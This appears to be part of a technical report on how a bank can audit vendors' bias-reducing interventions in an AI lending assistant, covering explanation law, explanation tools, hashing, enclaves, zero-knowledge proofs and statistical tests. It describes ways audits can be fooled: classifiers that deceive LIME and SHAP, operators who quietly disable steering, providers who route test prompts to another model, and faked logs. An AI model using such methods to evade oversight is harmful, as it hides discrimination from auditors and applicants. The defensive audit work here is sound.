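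The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the new rule took effect on 21 July and removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results. Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association have sued over the amendments (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Whatever the outcome of the lawsuit, a vendor that promises an approval gap under 1 percentage point still has to deliver one, even where a larger gap would be lawful.

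NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) covers criticism of the framework that the OCC issued in November. Better Markets, a group that lobbies for tougher financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, along with independent audits of lending models. ECOA already provides much of what the group asks for on explanations. The audits would be the bigger change, because a refused applicant cannot check whether the reasons in the letter are true.

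From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help someone whose file contains another person's debts, but it would help less if the file is correct and contains 200 items, since a list of inputs doesn't show which ones led to the denial.

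### One applicant, two correct answers

Even an honest lender with a simple model has to choose how to identify the principal reasons. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

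Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for credit use (the share of their available credit they have drawn) and 10 for length of credit history. The averages in this example are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |

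The applicant's main problem is a short credit history when compared with the average person who just passed, but credit use when compared with the average of all applicants. The arithmetic is correct both times. The letter would probably mention both factors if they were the only two, but if there were 20 and the letter had room for four, the choice of average could determine which reasons the applicant is told.

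Neither ranking shows what would have changed the result. Suppose the pass mark is 54, and the maximum scores are 50 for credit use and 30 for history. The applicant scores 20 for credit use and 10 for history. A perfect history would raise the total only to 50, which is still a refusal, but raising credit use to 44 would be enough to pass. A lender that compares the applicant with those who just passed would therefore list history first, even though improving it alone could not have reversed the decision. The lender would have followed the commentary correctly, but an auditor would be wrong to infer from "length of history" that a longer history alone would have led to approval.

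### The EU right to an explanation

EU law puts more weight on whether a person can contest a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. People subject to such a decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

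The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide who owes that information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and passes the estimates to lenders. A German court had found that a low score led the lender to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the CJEU (2023) ruled that where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the agency could reply that it had made no decision, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information, so nobody would have to explain the score.

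The lending assistant could create the same gap, since a vendor may hold the model's internals while the bank writes to the applicant. The SCHUFA case involved an outside agency's score rather than a tool that a bank runs itself, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant's recommendation counts as the decision. But the reasoning in that case suggests measuring how often officers approve the files that the assistant refers to them. If they approve 40%, they are plainly making their own decisions, but if they approve 1%, a court might well conclude that the recommendation is the decision.

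In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit. The Viennese court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

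That court had appointed an expert to list what the firm should disclose. The expert wanted the personal data the firm had used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the firm's answer. She could then have tested whether the formula she was given produced other people's scores, which is close to what an auditor would do.

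The CJEU did not adopt this list but held that a person is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people could not use either. Complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. The court also said that if the profiling behind the refusal differed from the version shown to CK, the firm would have to explain the difference.

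The judgment suggests that an explanation could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, such as "with €200 less debt, you would have been accepted." Of everything in these laws, this comes closest to what an auditor needs, because it is a prediction about the model that somebody can test by running the changed application.

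The CJEU held that a company which objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. The applicant may therefore receive a short explanation while an independent body sees the material behind it. A similar division would suit a safety audit, with the public reading the auditor's opinion and only the auditor examining the model.

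The GDPR's condition that a decision be "solely" automated leaves room for dispute when an officer is involved. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive covers creditworthiness assessments that merely involve automated processing of personal data, and its provisions apply from 20 November 2026. Consumers can request a clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review. The lending assistant would almost certainly meet this threshold for consumer loans within the directive's scope.

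### The AI Act's later start

Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that the EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. High-risk systems will need technical documentation, logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy, all of which would make an auditor's work easier. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

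Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, people adversely affected by a decision that relied on a listed high-risk system also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

The start date of this right is less clear. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On that reading, the right has existed since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is in the postponed part. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. An auditor shouldn't certify compliance on either reading without legal advice.

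### What explanation tools can and cannot establish

Unlike a scorecard, a model with billions of weights does not show how many points each factor adds to a score. Lenders that use complex models therefore often use post-hoc explanation tools, the best known of which are LIME and SHAP.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of a credit application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation.

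SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from a reference applicant or group, switches the real applicant's factors in one at a time, and notes how much each one moves the output. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders, or estimates that average. For a plain scorecard, the result is simple:

contribution of a factor = applicant's points − average points in the reference group

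With all applicants as the reference group, SHAP gives the applicant in the table −18 for credit use and −12 for history. With only those who just passed, it gives −10 and −15. A SHAP user therefore still has to choose between the two averages in the commentary, and may not notice making that choice if they accept the software's default reference group.

When factors interact, a factor's contribution can also differ from the effect of changing it. For example, a model might refuse anyone with a recent missed payment or high debts. Suppose an applicant has both, and SHAP compares them with a reference applicant who has neither. Whichever factor SHAP adds first accounts for the whole refusal, and the second adds nothing. SHAP averages over the two orders, so it attributes half the refusal to each factor. But correcting only one of them would not change the decision, because the other would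 still cause a refusal.

Different tools can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 84% said they had encountered such conflicts in their work. They then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One was German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. The explanations often conflicted, and practitioners who had to choose between them often used rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar tool.

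Two of their measures show why it can be misleading to say that the tools mostly agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* factors that two tools have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also put in the same position. Suppose one tool ranks the top four factors as income, credit use, missed payments and loan size, and another ranks them as credit use, income, length of history and missed payments. They share three of four factors, so feature agreement is 75%. No factor has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is zero. A letter that names all four factors would look similar whichever tool the bank used, but a letter that names only the top factor would give income with the first tool and credit use with the second.

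Disagreement by itself doesn't prove any tool wrong, since the tools may be measuring slightly different things, as the two averages do. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) is more worrying for an auditor because it showed that somebody could build a classifier that discriminates against real people while these tools produce innocent-looking explanations of it. This works because the tools test a model on altered applications that often look unlike real ones, and a model can treat the two differently. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on criminal justice and credit datasets, but did not show that any lender has done it. Still, an explanation that a vendor generated with a tool of its own choosing is weak evidence if the vendor has a reason to hide something.

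*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the non-profit research group FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, is the most relevant test of such tools for lending. It evaluated tools from seven technology companies, alongside open-source methods, on credit underwriting models. Among other things, it checked whether the factors a tool named were related to the model's predictions. Some tools identified such factors reliably, but performance varied with the tool, the model and the task, and no tool was best at everything. This result is more hopeful than the other two, and it supports the position in the CFPB's withdrawn footnote that a lender may be able to use these tools but has to validate them on its own model.

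Research in 2026 has concentrated on whether such explanations do what the law requires. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most academic work meant to connect explanation tools with legal requirements fails to do so. It also describes a paper by Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". A third paper argues that the mathematics of the most popular methods prevents them from showing a person whether the decision about them was wrong. That limit seems to apply to any tool that only describes a model. If a model has learned to penalise people for living near a bus station, a perfect explanation would show that the bus station counted against them, but somebody would still have to decide whether it should have.

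### Turning a stated reason into a test

These laws require a reason that a person can use or contest. The auditor of a safety intervention needs to know whether changing the stated cause changes the outcome. A reason can satisfy the law but fail this test, as "length of history" did for the applicant with 30 points.

A counterfactual explanation can meet both requirements. If a bank tells an applicant that lower debts would have led to approval, the applicant can work towards that and the auditor can test whether it is true. Suppose the auditor takes 500 applications that the lending assistant referred and for which the bank recorded a principal reason. For each, the auditor changes that factor to a value typical of approved applicants, leaves the rest alone and runs the assistant again. The auditor then repeats the test with a randomly chosen factor that the bank did not name. If the recommendation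 switches to "approve" in 300 cases when the named factor changes and in 40 when the random one does, the stated reasons are connected to the model's behaviour, but if both counts are near 40, they are not.

A stated reason can be accurate even if changing that factor alone doesn't change the decision. The applicant with both a missed payment and high debts would still be refused if only one of these were fixed. The auditor should therefore also change the named factors together, and record how far the model's probability of answering "approve" moves as well as whether its answer changes. The altered applications also have to be plausible. If an auditor doubles an applicant's income but leaves their tax bill the same, the model may react to the mismatch.

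This test needs only inputs and outputs, so a bank could run it on either vendor's model. Passing it would not support Vendor A's mechanism claim, because a bank could send every applicant accurate and useful reasons without knowing whether the direction Vendor A suppressed represents ethnicity or a proxy for it.

The law is stricter than a typical audit in that it entitles every refused applicant to accurate reasons, while an auditor might accept an effect that holds on average. If a bank refuses 20,000 people a year and its explanations are right 95% of the time, 1,000 of them receive inaccurate reasons.

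Either vendor's intervention can also make the bank's existing explanations wrong. Suppose the bank validated its explanation tool before Vendor A switched on the edit, and the tool still queries an unedited copy of the model. The bank would then be sending applicants reasons from a model that wasn't used in the decision to refuse them. To rule this out, the auditor has to confirm that the tool queried the same version of the model that produced the recommendation.

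## Checking that the deployed system contains the intervention

A safety intervention that runs only on the vendor's test server does not benefit an applicant. A vendor can also be honestly mistaken about whether the intervention is running in the deployed system. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded replies from its Claude models and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The auditor therefore needs an exact record of the intervention and evidence that the live system matches it.

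### Records for a concept-level intervention

For steering, the auditor should ask for the vector (or the concept's identifier), the layers where it acts, its strength, the rule that triggers it, and the code that applies it.

Much of this evidence can fit in a short file. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM add-on for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The add-on's steering settings are the method, the strength coefficient, the layers, and the path to the vector. The path only identifies the vector file, so the auditor also needs the file itself. Any request can override these default settings, so the auditor also needs either the code that sends the requests or a log of the settings each request used.

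The trigger rule can be more complicated. *EasySteer*, a steering program from Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), can limit an edit to certain layers, positions, tokens or stages of processing, and can apply several vectors at once. If Vendor A's edit acted only on the name field, it would miss an applicant's first language. The strength can also be set by a rule instead of fixed at a single number. The system in *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) picks from a list the largest strength that keeps the model's next-token probabilities within a set distance of the unsteered ones. To record that edit, a vendor has to supply the list and the distance limit.

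If Vendor A neutralises ethnicity the way Karvonen and Marks neutralised race in their hiring models, the record must also include the midpoint between the two groups.

### Records for fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the auditor should ask for the weights before and after training, the training data, the loss or reward (the formula that scored the model's outputs during training), and the training logs. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the weight difference:

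weight difference = weights after − weights before

If the weights did not change at all, no training took place, but a real change can be very small. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion weights for 256 steps at a low learning rate. The square root of the sum of the squared weight changes was only 0.0035.

The records also have to agree with one another. If Vendor B reports training on 10,000 examples in batches of 20, one pass through the data should take 500 steps. A log with only 50 steps would mean that the training used at most 1,000 of the examples. To check that these examples produced the new weights, the auditor can repeat the training from the old weights. The result probably won't match exactly, because computers round sums differently depending on the order of addition, but both runs should change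 the old weights by similar amounts and in similar directions.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model file gives a different hash. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

The auditor hashes the weights, vector, configuration and code during testing, and later compares those hashes with hashes of the files on the bank's servers. Hashing is quick even for large models. Gemma-3-12B takes up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which an ordinary server can hash in a minute or so.

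Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that the server is using the file. Hashes can also differ for a legitimate reason. If the bank compresses the weights to save memory, their hash changes, and the auditor has to test the compressed version instead.

### Attested execution

Secure hardware can connect the hash to the running system. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated and encrypted area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what an enclave contains:

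1. The auditor sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The processor signs a report containing that number and a hash of the code and configuration that the enclave started with.
3. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, and the hash against the version they tested. The random number stops the operator from sending an old report.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to audit AI models inside a secure enclave. The enclave loads the model, the audit code and the test data, runs the tests, and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of all three to the result. When customers use the model later, an enclave checks the hash of the weights and stops if it doesn't match the audited model's. For each reply, it can also sign a statement linking the reply to the model, the prompt and the audit result. A bank could keep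 such a statement for every loan application.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs language models, produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000.

Newer GPUs support secure execution themselves, which removes most of this slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that throughput falls by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses on the newer B200 of about 1–3% for running models and 10–13% for training them, with models of up to 397 billion weights. Losses were 30–40% when the software was poorly configured. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they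 did not test whether the protection resists attack. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on enclaves, and an auditor who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip maker.

Attestation also may not show that Vendor A's edit ran, because the signed report covers only the code and configuration at startup. If that code lets a request set the steering strength to zero, the report would be valid whether or not the edit ran. The auditor has to read the code and either insist on a version without the override or have the enclave sign the settings used for each reply.

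### Zero-knowledge proofs

A vendor can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular set of weights produced a particular output, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the weights, which resembles a hash and prevents the vendor from switching to other weights later. It then runs the model and generates a proof for the auditor to check. If the cryptography is sound, the chance of a false proof passing is negligible.

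These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and 2.4 seconds to verify the proof. A lighter method in the same paper takes about 12 milliseconds to verify but discloses some of the weights. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion weights, on an input of only 16 tokens took 526 seconds on ordinary processors.

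A chatbot runs the model again for every token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model. The lending assistant is easier because it gives a one-word answer. Proofs for 100 randomly chosen recommendations would take about 11 hours at 388 seconds each, or more if the applications were long. For Vendor A, the proof must include the edit in the calculation. Otherwise it would show only that the unedited model ran.

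Proving that certain data produced certain weights is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition network. At that rate, Vendor B's 500 steps would take more than five days, and its language model would be far larger than that network.

Liang and colleagues' method proves how well a finished model scores on a test, although they call it a proof of training. The vendor commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so it can't adjust the weights to suit the test. The vendor then proves the score. The operations that Liang and colleagues benchmarked took 41–59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. The method could tie a test result to Vendor B's weights, but it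 couldn't show that the 10,000 corrective examples produced those weights.

### Statistical comparison with a reference model

An auditor who can only send requests to a service has to judge from its replies whether it runs the right model. Exact comparison doesn't work, because rounding differences can change a reply even when nothing is wrong. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same input, run 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter model with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. Statistical tests are therefore used to check for differences larger than a service running the right model would produce.

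*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how improbable each of the service's replies is. It adjusts for the service's temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and counts the replies that are still improbable. A high count suggests that another model wrote some of the replies.

The *DiFR* method needs more cooperation from the service. If the service shares the seed that fixes its random choices, the auditor can predict over 98% of its tokens. In a second version, the service sends a compressed summary of its activations with each reply.

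Two other tests compare a service with its own earlier behaviour, so they need no reference copy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and track the probabilities of the reply's first token. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for inputs on which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the weights can then change the answer.

In the table, AUC measures how well a test separates altered models from unaltered ones. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

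| Test | Model size (weights) | Reported accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | 27 and 31 billion | With 200 requests, false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of honest services; when another model wrote 10% of replies, detection in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 set-ups | Under $0.16 and 2–8 minutes on a GPU per audit |
| *DiFR*, shared seed | 8 to 30 billion | AUC above 0.999 for detecting weights compressed to 4 bits, within 300 tokens | No extra cost to the provider; the auditor reruns the text |
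| *DiFR*, activation summaries | 8 to 30 billion | AUC above 0.999 for the same change, with 2 tokens | A few extra bytes per token |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 0.5 to 8 billion | AUC of 0.915 across many small changes | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 0.5 to 9 billion | AUC of 0.9 across many small changes | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

The test is worse at detecting the kind of change that matters to an auditor of safety interventions. One substitute in the *API-TAIL* tests was the previous release of the claimed model, running on its developer's own platform. With short replies and 200 requests, the test detected this substitute in 42% of audits when it produced 10% of the replies, and in 78% when it produced a quarter of them. With long replies, the detection rate was at most 7%, even when the substitute produced a quarter of the replies.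 Vendor B's models before and after fine-tuning may be even more alike than those two releases, so a pass is weak evidence that the fine-tuned version is running. A failure can also mislead, because a service that openly adds its own instructions to prompts failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

The lending assistant's one-word answers also contain much less evidence than the replies of up to 400 tokens that Mei and colleagues used. The auditor should ask for the probabilities of "approve" and "refer" as well, and include applications for which these are nearly equal. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise them and send them to a different model.

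### Steering settings, weight differences and adapters

An auditor can read a steering configuration line by line in a few minutes, but an operator can easily change it after the audit. Setting one number to zero turns steering off without changing the hash of the weights. An operator has a reason to do this because steering can slow the model. When Xu and colleagues steered every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 12.3% on short outputs and 6.5% on long ones.

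Nobody can tell what full fine-tuning did by reading a weight difference with 12 billion entries. But the operator can't undo the fine-tuning by changing a setting. They would have to load different weights, which would have a different hash.

A low-rank adapter lies between a steering vector and full fine-tuning. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 stores two thin matrices totaling 65,536 numbers. The adapter is small enough to keep as a separate file with its own hash, though it is still not human-readable. As with a steering vector, the operator can start the server without the file, unless the vendor has merged it into the main weights. Adapters are also harder to detect from outside than full fine-tuning. In tests by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, one step of adapter training moved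 the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning.

### Checking vendors A and B

For Vendor A, the auditor hashes the vector, midpoint, configuration and code, confirms that no request can override them, and draws 1,000 applications at random from the bank's log. If Vendor A's edit moves activations to the midpoint, it is easy to check, because every edited activation has the same value along the edited direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the midpoint was 2, so an applicant's activation that started at 2.8 should be at 2 immediately after the edit, and if the log still shows 2.8, the edit didn't run.

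A vendor could write 2 in the log without running anything, so the auditor should also rerun some of the applications on a separate copy and compare the probabilities of "approve". The bank's software may also cause small differences. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run at steering strength zero to measure how far the serving software differs from the reference model before any steering. The auditor can likewise compare the two systems with the edit off and then with it on.

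If all 1,000 applications pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the edit fails to run on at most about 3 in 1,000 applications. At a bank that handles 100,000 applications a year, up to about 300 could still be processed without the edit each year.

For Vendor B, the auditor compares the hash of the weights on every server with the hash of the weights they tested. If 11 servers match and one doesn't, Vendor B fails. The auditor also subtracts the old weights from the new ones to confirm that training changed them, and checks the logs against the 10,000 examples. Without secure hardware, the auditor has to either compute the hashes on the servers or trust the bank's staff to do it, and neither method shows for certain which weights a server is using.

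Passing every check shows only that Vendor A's system applies a particular direction, a list of numbers, to the applications. The results would be the same whether that direction represented ethnicity or neighbourhood. A change in recommendations wouldn't show which it represents either, because, as *SteerCheck* (2026) points out, a direction that disrupts the model in general can also change its behaviour. To find out whether the direction is labelled correctly, the auditor has to test what it represents.

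## Measuring whether behaviour changed

An intervention can run every time it is applied and still not change the system's behaviour. After confirming that the intervention is present, the auditor tests its claimed effect by comparing how the system behaves with and without it.

### Setting up the comparison

The best comparison is between two runs of one model on the same inputs, with the intervention as the only difference. The auditor can switch off steering or a separately stored adapter and run the inputs again. Full fine-tuning can't be switched off, so the auditor needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from just before the training. If Vendor B kept only the finished model, nobody can measure the effect of its 10,000 corrective examples.

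Other settings have to stay the same too. If a vendor ships new instructions along with its fine-tuned weights, comparing the old system with the new one measures the combined effect of both changes. The bank may not care which change caused the difference, but the vendor should then make its claim about the two changes together.

The vendor must not have used the test inputs to build or tune the intervention. If a vendor tries 20 steering strengths and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, deals with this by splitting the test instructions for each concept in half, choosing the strength on one half and scoring the method on the other. With fine-tuning, the main danger is that the training examples included the test applications or close copies of them.

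The auditor fixes the scoring rule in advance, like the pass marks, and the rule has to cover answers that don't fit the expected format. If an edit makes the assistant reply with a stray word in 30 pairs, dropping those pairs could make the edit look fairer than it is, because it may fail on the very applications where ethnicity used to affect the decision. The format of a test can also hide damage. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) in 16 models. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The lending assistant in effect answers a multiple-choice question, so if the bank also wants it to write notes for the human officer, the auditor has to score those notes too.

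Finally, the test should compare the intervention with a strong, simple alternative, usually a prompt. If a sentence telling the assistant to ignore ethnicity worked as well as Vendor A's edit, the effect claim would still be true, but the bank would have little reason to buy the edit. Prompts don't always work, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed, but the comparison is fair only if someone has put real effort into the prompt. If a vendor tunes its edit for months and writes the competing prompt in a minute, the edit will probably do better.

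### Reading the counts

Suppose the auditor tries the test on 500 of the bank's 8,000 matched pairs. Without an intervention, the assistant gives the two applicants different recommendations in 60 pairs. It favours the first group in 45 of them and the second group in 15, which produces the approval gap of 6 percentage points. The recommendations differ in 15 pairs with Vendor A's edit and in 10 pairs with Vendor B's model.

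For shares this small, taking the result plus or minus two standard errors becomes unreliable. The Wilson interval works better. With *p* as the measured share, *n* as the number of pairs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Version | Differing pairs out of 500 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 | 12% | 9.4% to 15.1% |
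| Vendor A | 15 | 3% | 1.8% to 4.9% |
| Vendor B | 10 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |

Both vendors clearly reduced the number of differing pairs. Vendor B's model made a third fewer biased recommendations than Vendor A's on these 500 pairs, but the test doesn't show that this is true in general.

Overlapping intervals alone don't settle whether Vendor B is better. Because both vendors faced the same pairs, the auditor can make a sharper comparison using only the pairs on which one vendor failed and the other didn't. If both vendors failed on 4 pairs, then Vendor A alone failed on 11 and Vendor B alone failed on 6. If the vendors were equally good, each of those 17 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would happen about a third of the time. The best case for Vendor B is that all 10 of its failures were also among Vendor A's 15, which gives a split of 5 to 0. Even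 a split that uneven would happen by chance 1 time in 16, which is more often than the usual threshold of 1 in 20. So these results don't justify calling Vendor B better, however the failures overlap.

A larger test might distinguish a true rate of 3% from a true rate of 2%. The auditor needs about 3,800 pairs for an 80% chance of doing so, and the bank has 8,000.

The pass mark was at most 3% differing pairs. Both vendors met it on the raw count, Vendor A at exactly 3%, but both intervals extend above 3%, so neither vendor has shown that its true rate is low enough.

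The totals can also hide new errors. A drop from 60 differing pairs to 15 might mean that Vendor A's edit repaired 45 pairs and spoiled none, or that it repaired 55 and spoiled 10. In the second case, the edit introduced unequal treatment for some applicants, so the auditor should report the numbers of repaired and spoiled pairs separately. The auditor should also run the unedited model twice, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. If 8 pairs change between those runs, a difference of 8 pairs between the unedited and edited models is little evidence that the edit had an effect.

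### Zero failures

Even if Vendor B's model had treated both applicants alike in all 500 pairs, the 3/*n* calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, would give an upper limit of about 0.6% on the true rate of differing pairs. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an auditor therefore needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

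The rule assumes the tests are independent. If 500 prompts are rewordings of the same 10 requests, and the model treats rewordings alike, the auditor has closer to 10 tests than 500. The rule also fails if the developer fixes each failure and reruns the same tests until they all pass, because those tests are then part of the development process.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A simple program can score the lending assistant's one-word answers, but scoring a chatbot requires reading each reply and deciding whether it is harmful. Developers usually give that job to another language model, called the judge. Judges make mistakes, but the auditor can correct for them by measuring the share of harmful replies that the judge flags (*s*) and the share of harmless replies that it flags (*f*).

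measured rate = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%, a measured rate of 80% corresponds to a true rate of about 88%. A measured rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.2%, so most of the replies that the judge flagged were harmless. The correction therefore matters a great deal when harm is rare. If the measured rate is below 5%, the formula gives a negative number, either by chance or because the estimate of *f* is too high for these replies.

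Using the same judge error rates for both versions of the model can be a serious mistake, because steering can make text stilted and a judge may miss harmful advice that is badly written. For example, if half of the replies are harmful both before and after the edit, the judge might catch 90% of the harmful ones before but only 60% after, while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones each time. The measured rate of harmful replies would then fall from 47.5% to 32.5%, and the intervention would appear to work although the true rate had not changed.

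To avoid this, the auditor should have people label a random sample of replies from each version without knowing which version produced them, then calculate *s* and *f* separately for each. The samples can't be tiny, because uncertainty in *s* and *f* carries over into the corrected rate. If the labellers find 100 harmful replies and the judge flagged 90 of them, the 95% interval for *s* runs from about 83% to 94%.

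### Steering compared with prompting

Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* because earlier benchmarks tested only a few steering methods on a small scale. They used two layers in each of the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer. For each concept, a language model helped to write 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept. *AxBench* then tested whether each method could make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

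A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency, and the benchmark combined the three scores with a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give about 1.7. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, as happens when a model just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge".

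Prompting was best at controlling the model, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method competitive with them was one that Wu and colleagues introduced themselves, which learns its direction from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders did poorly, and worse than the plain subtraction method. These are separate networks that split a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one thing. Anthropic used one to find its Golden Gate Bridge feature. The subtraction method was among the best at detecting whether a concept was present, but lagged well behind prompting at controlling the model. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a direction that identifies ethnicity accurately will also be good for removing its influence.

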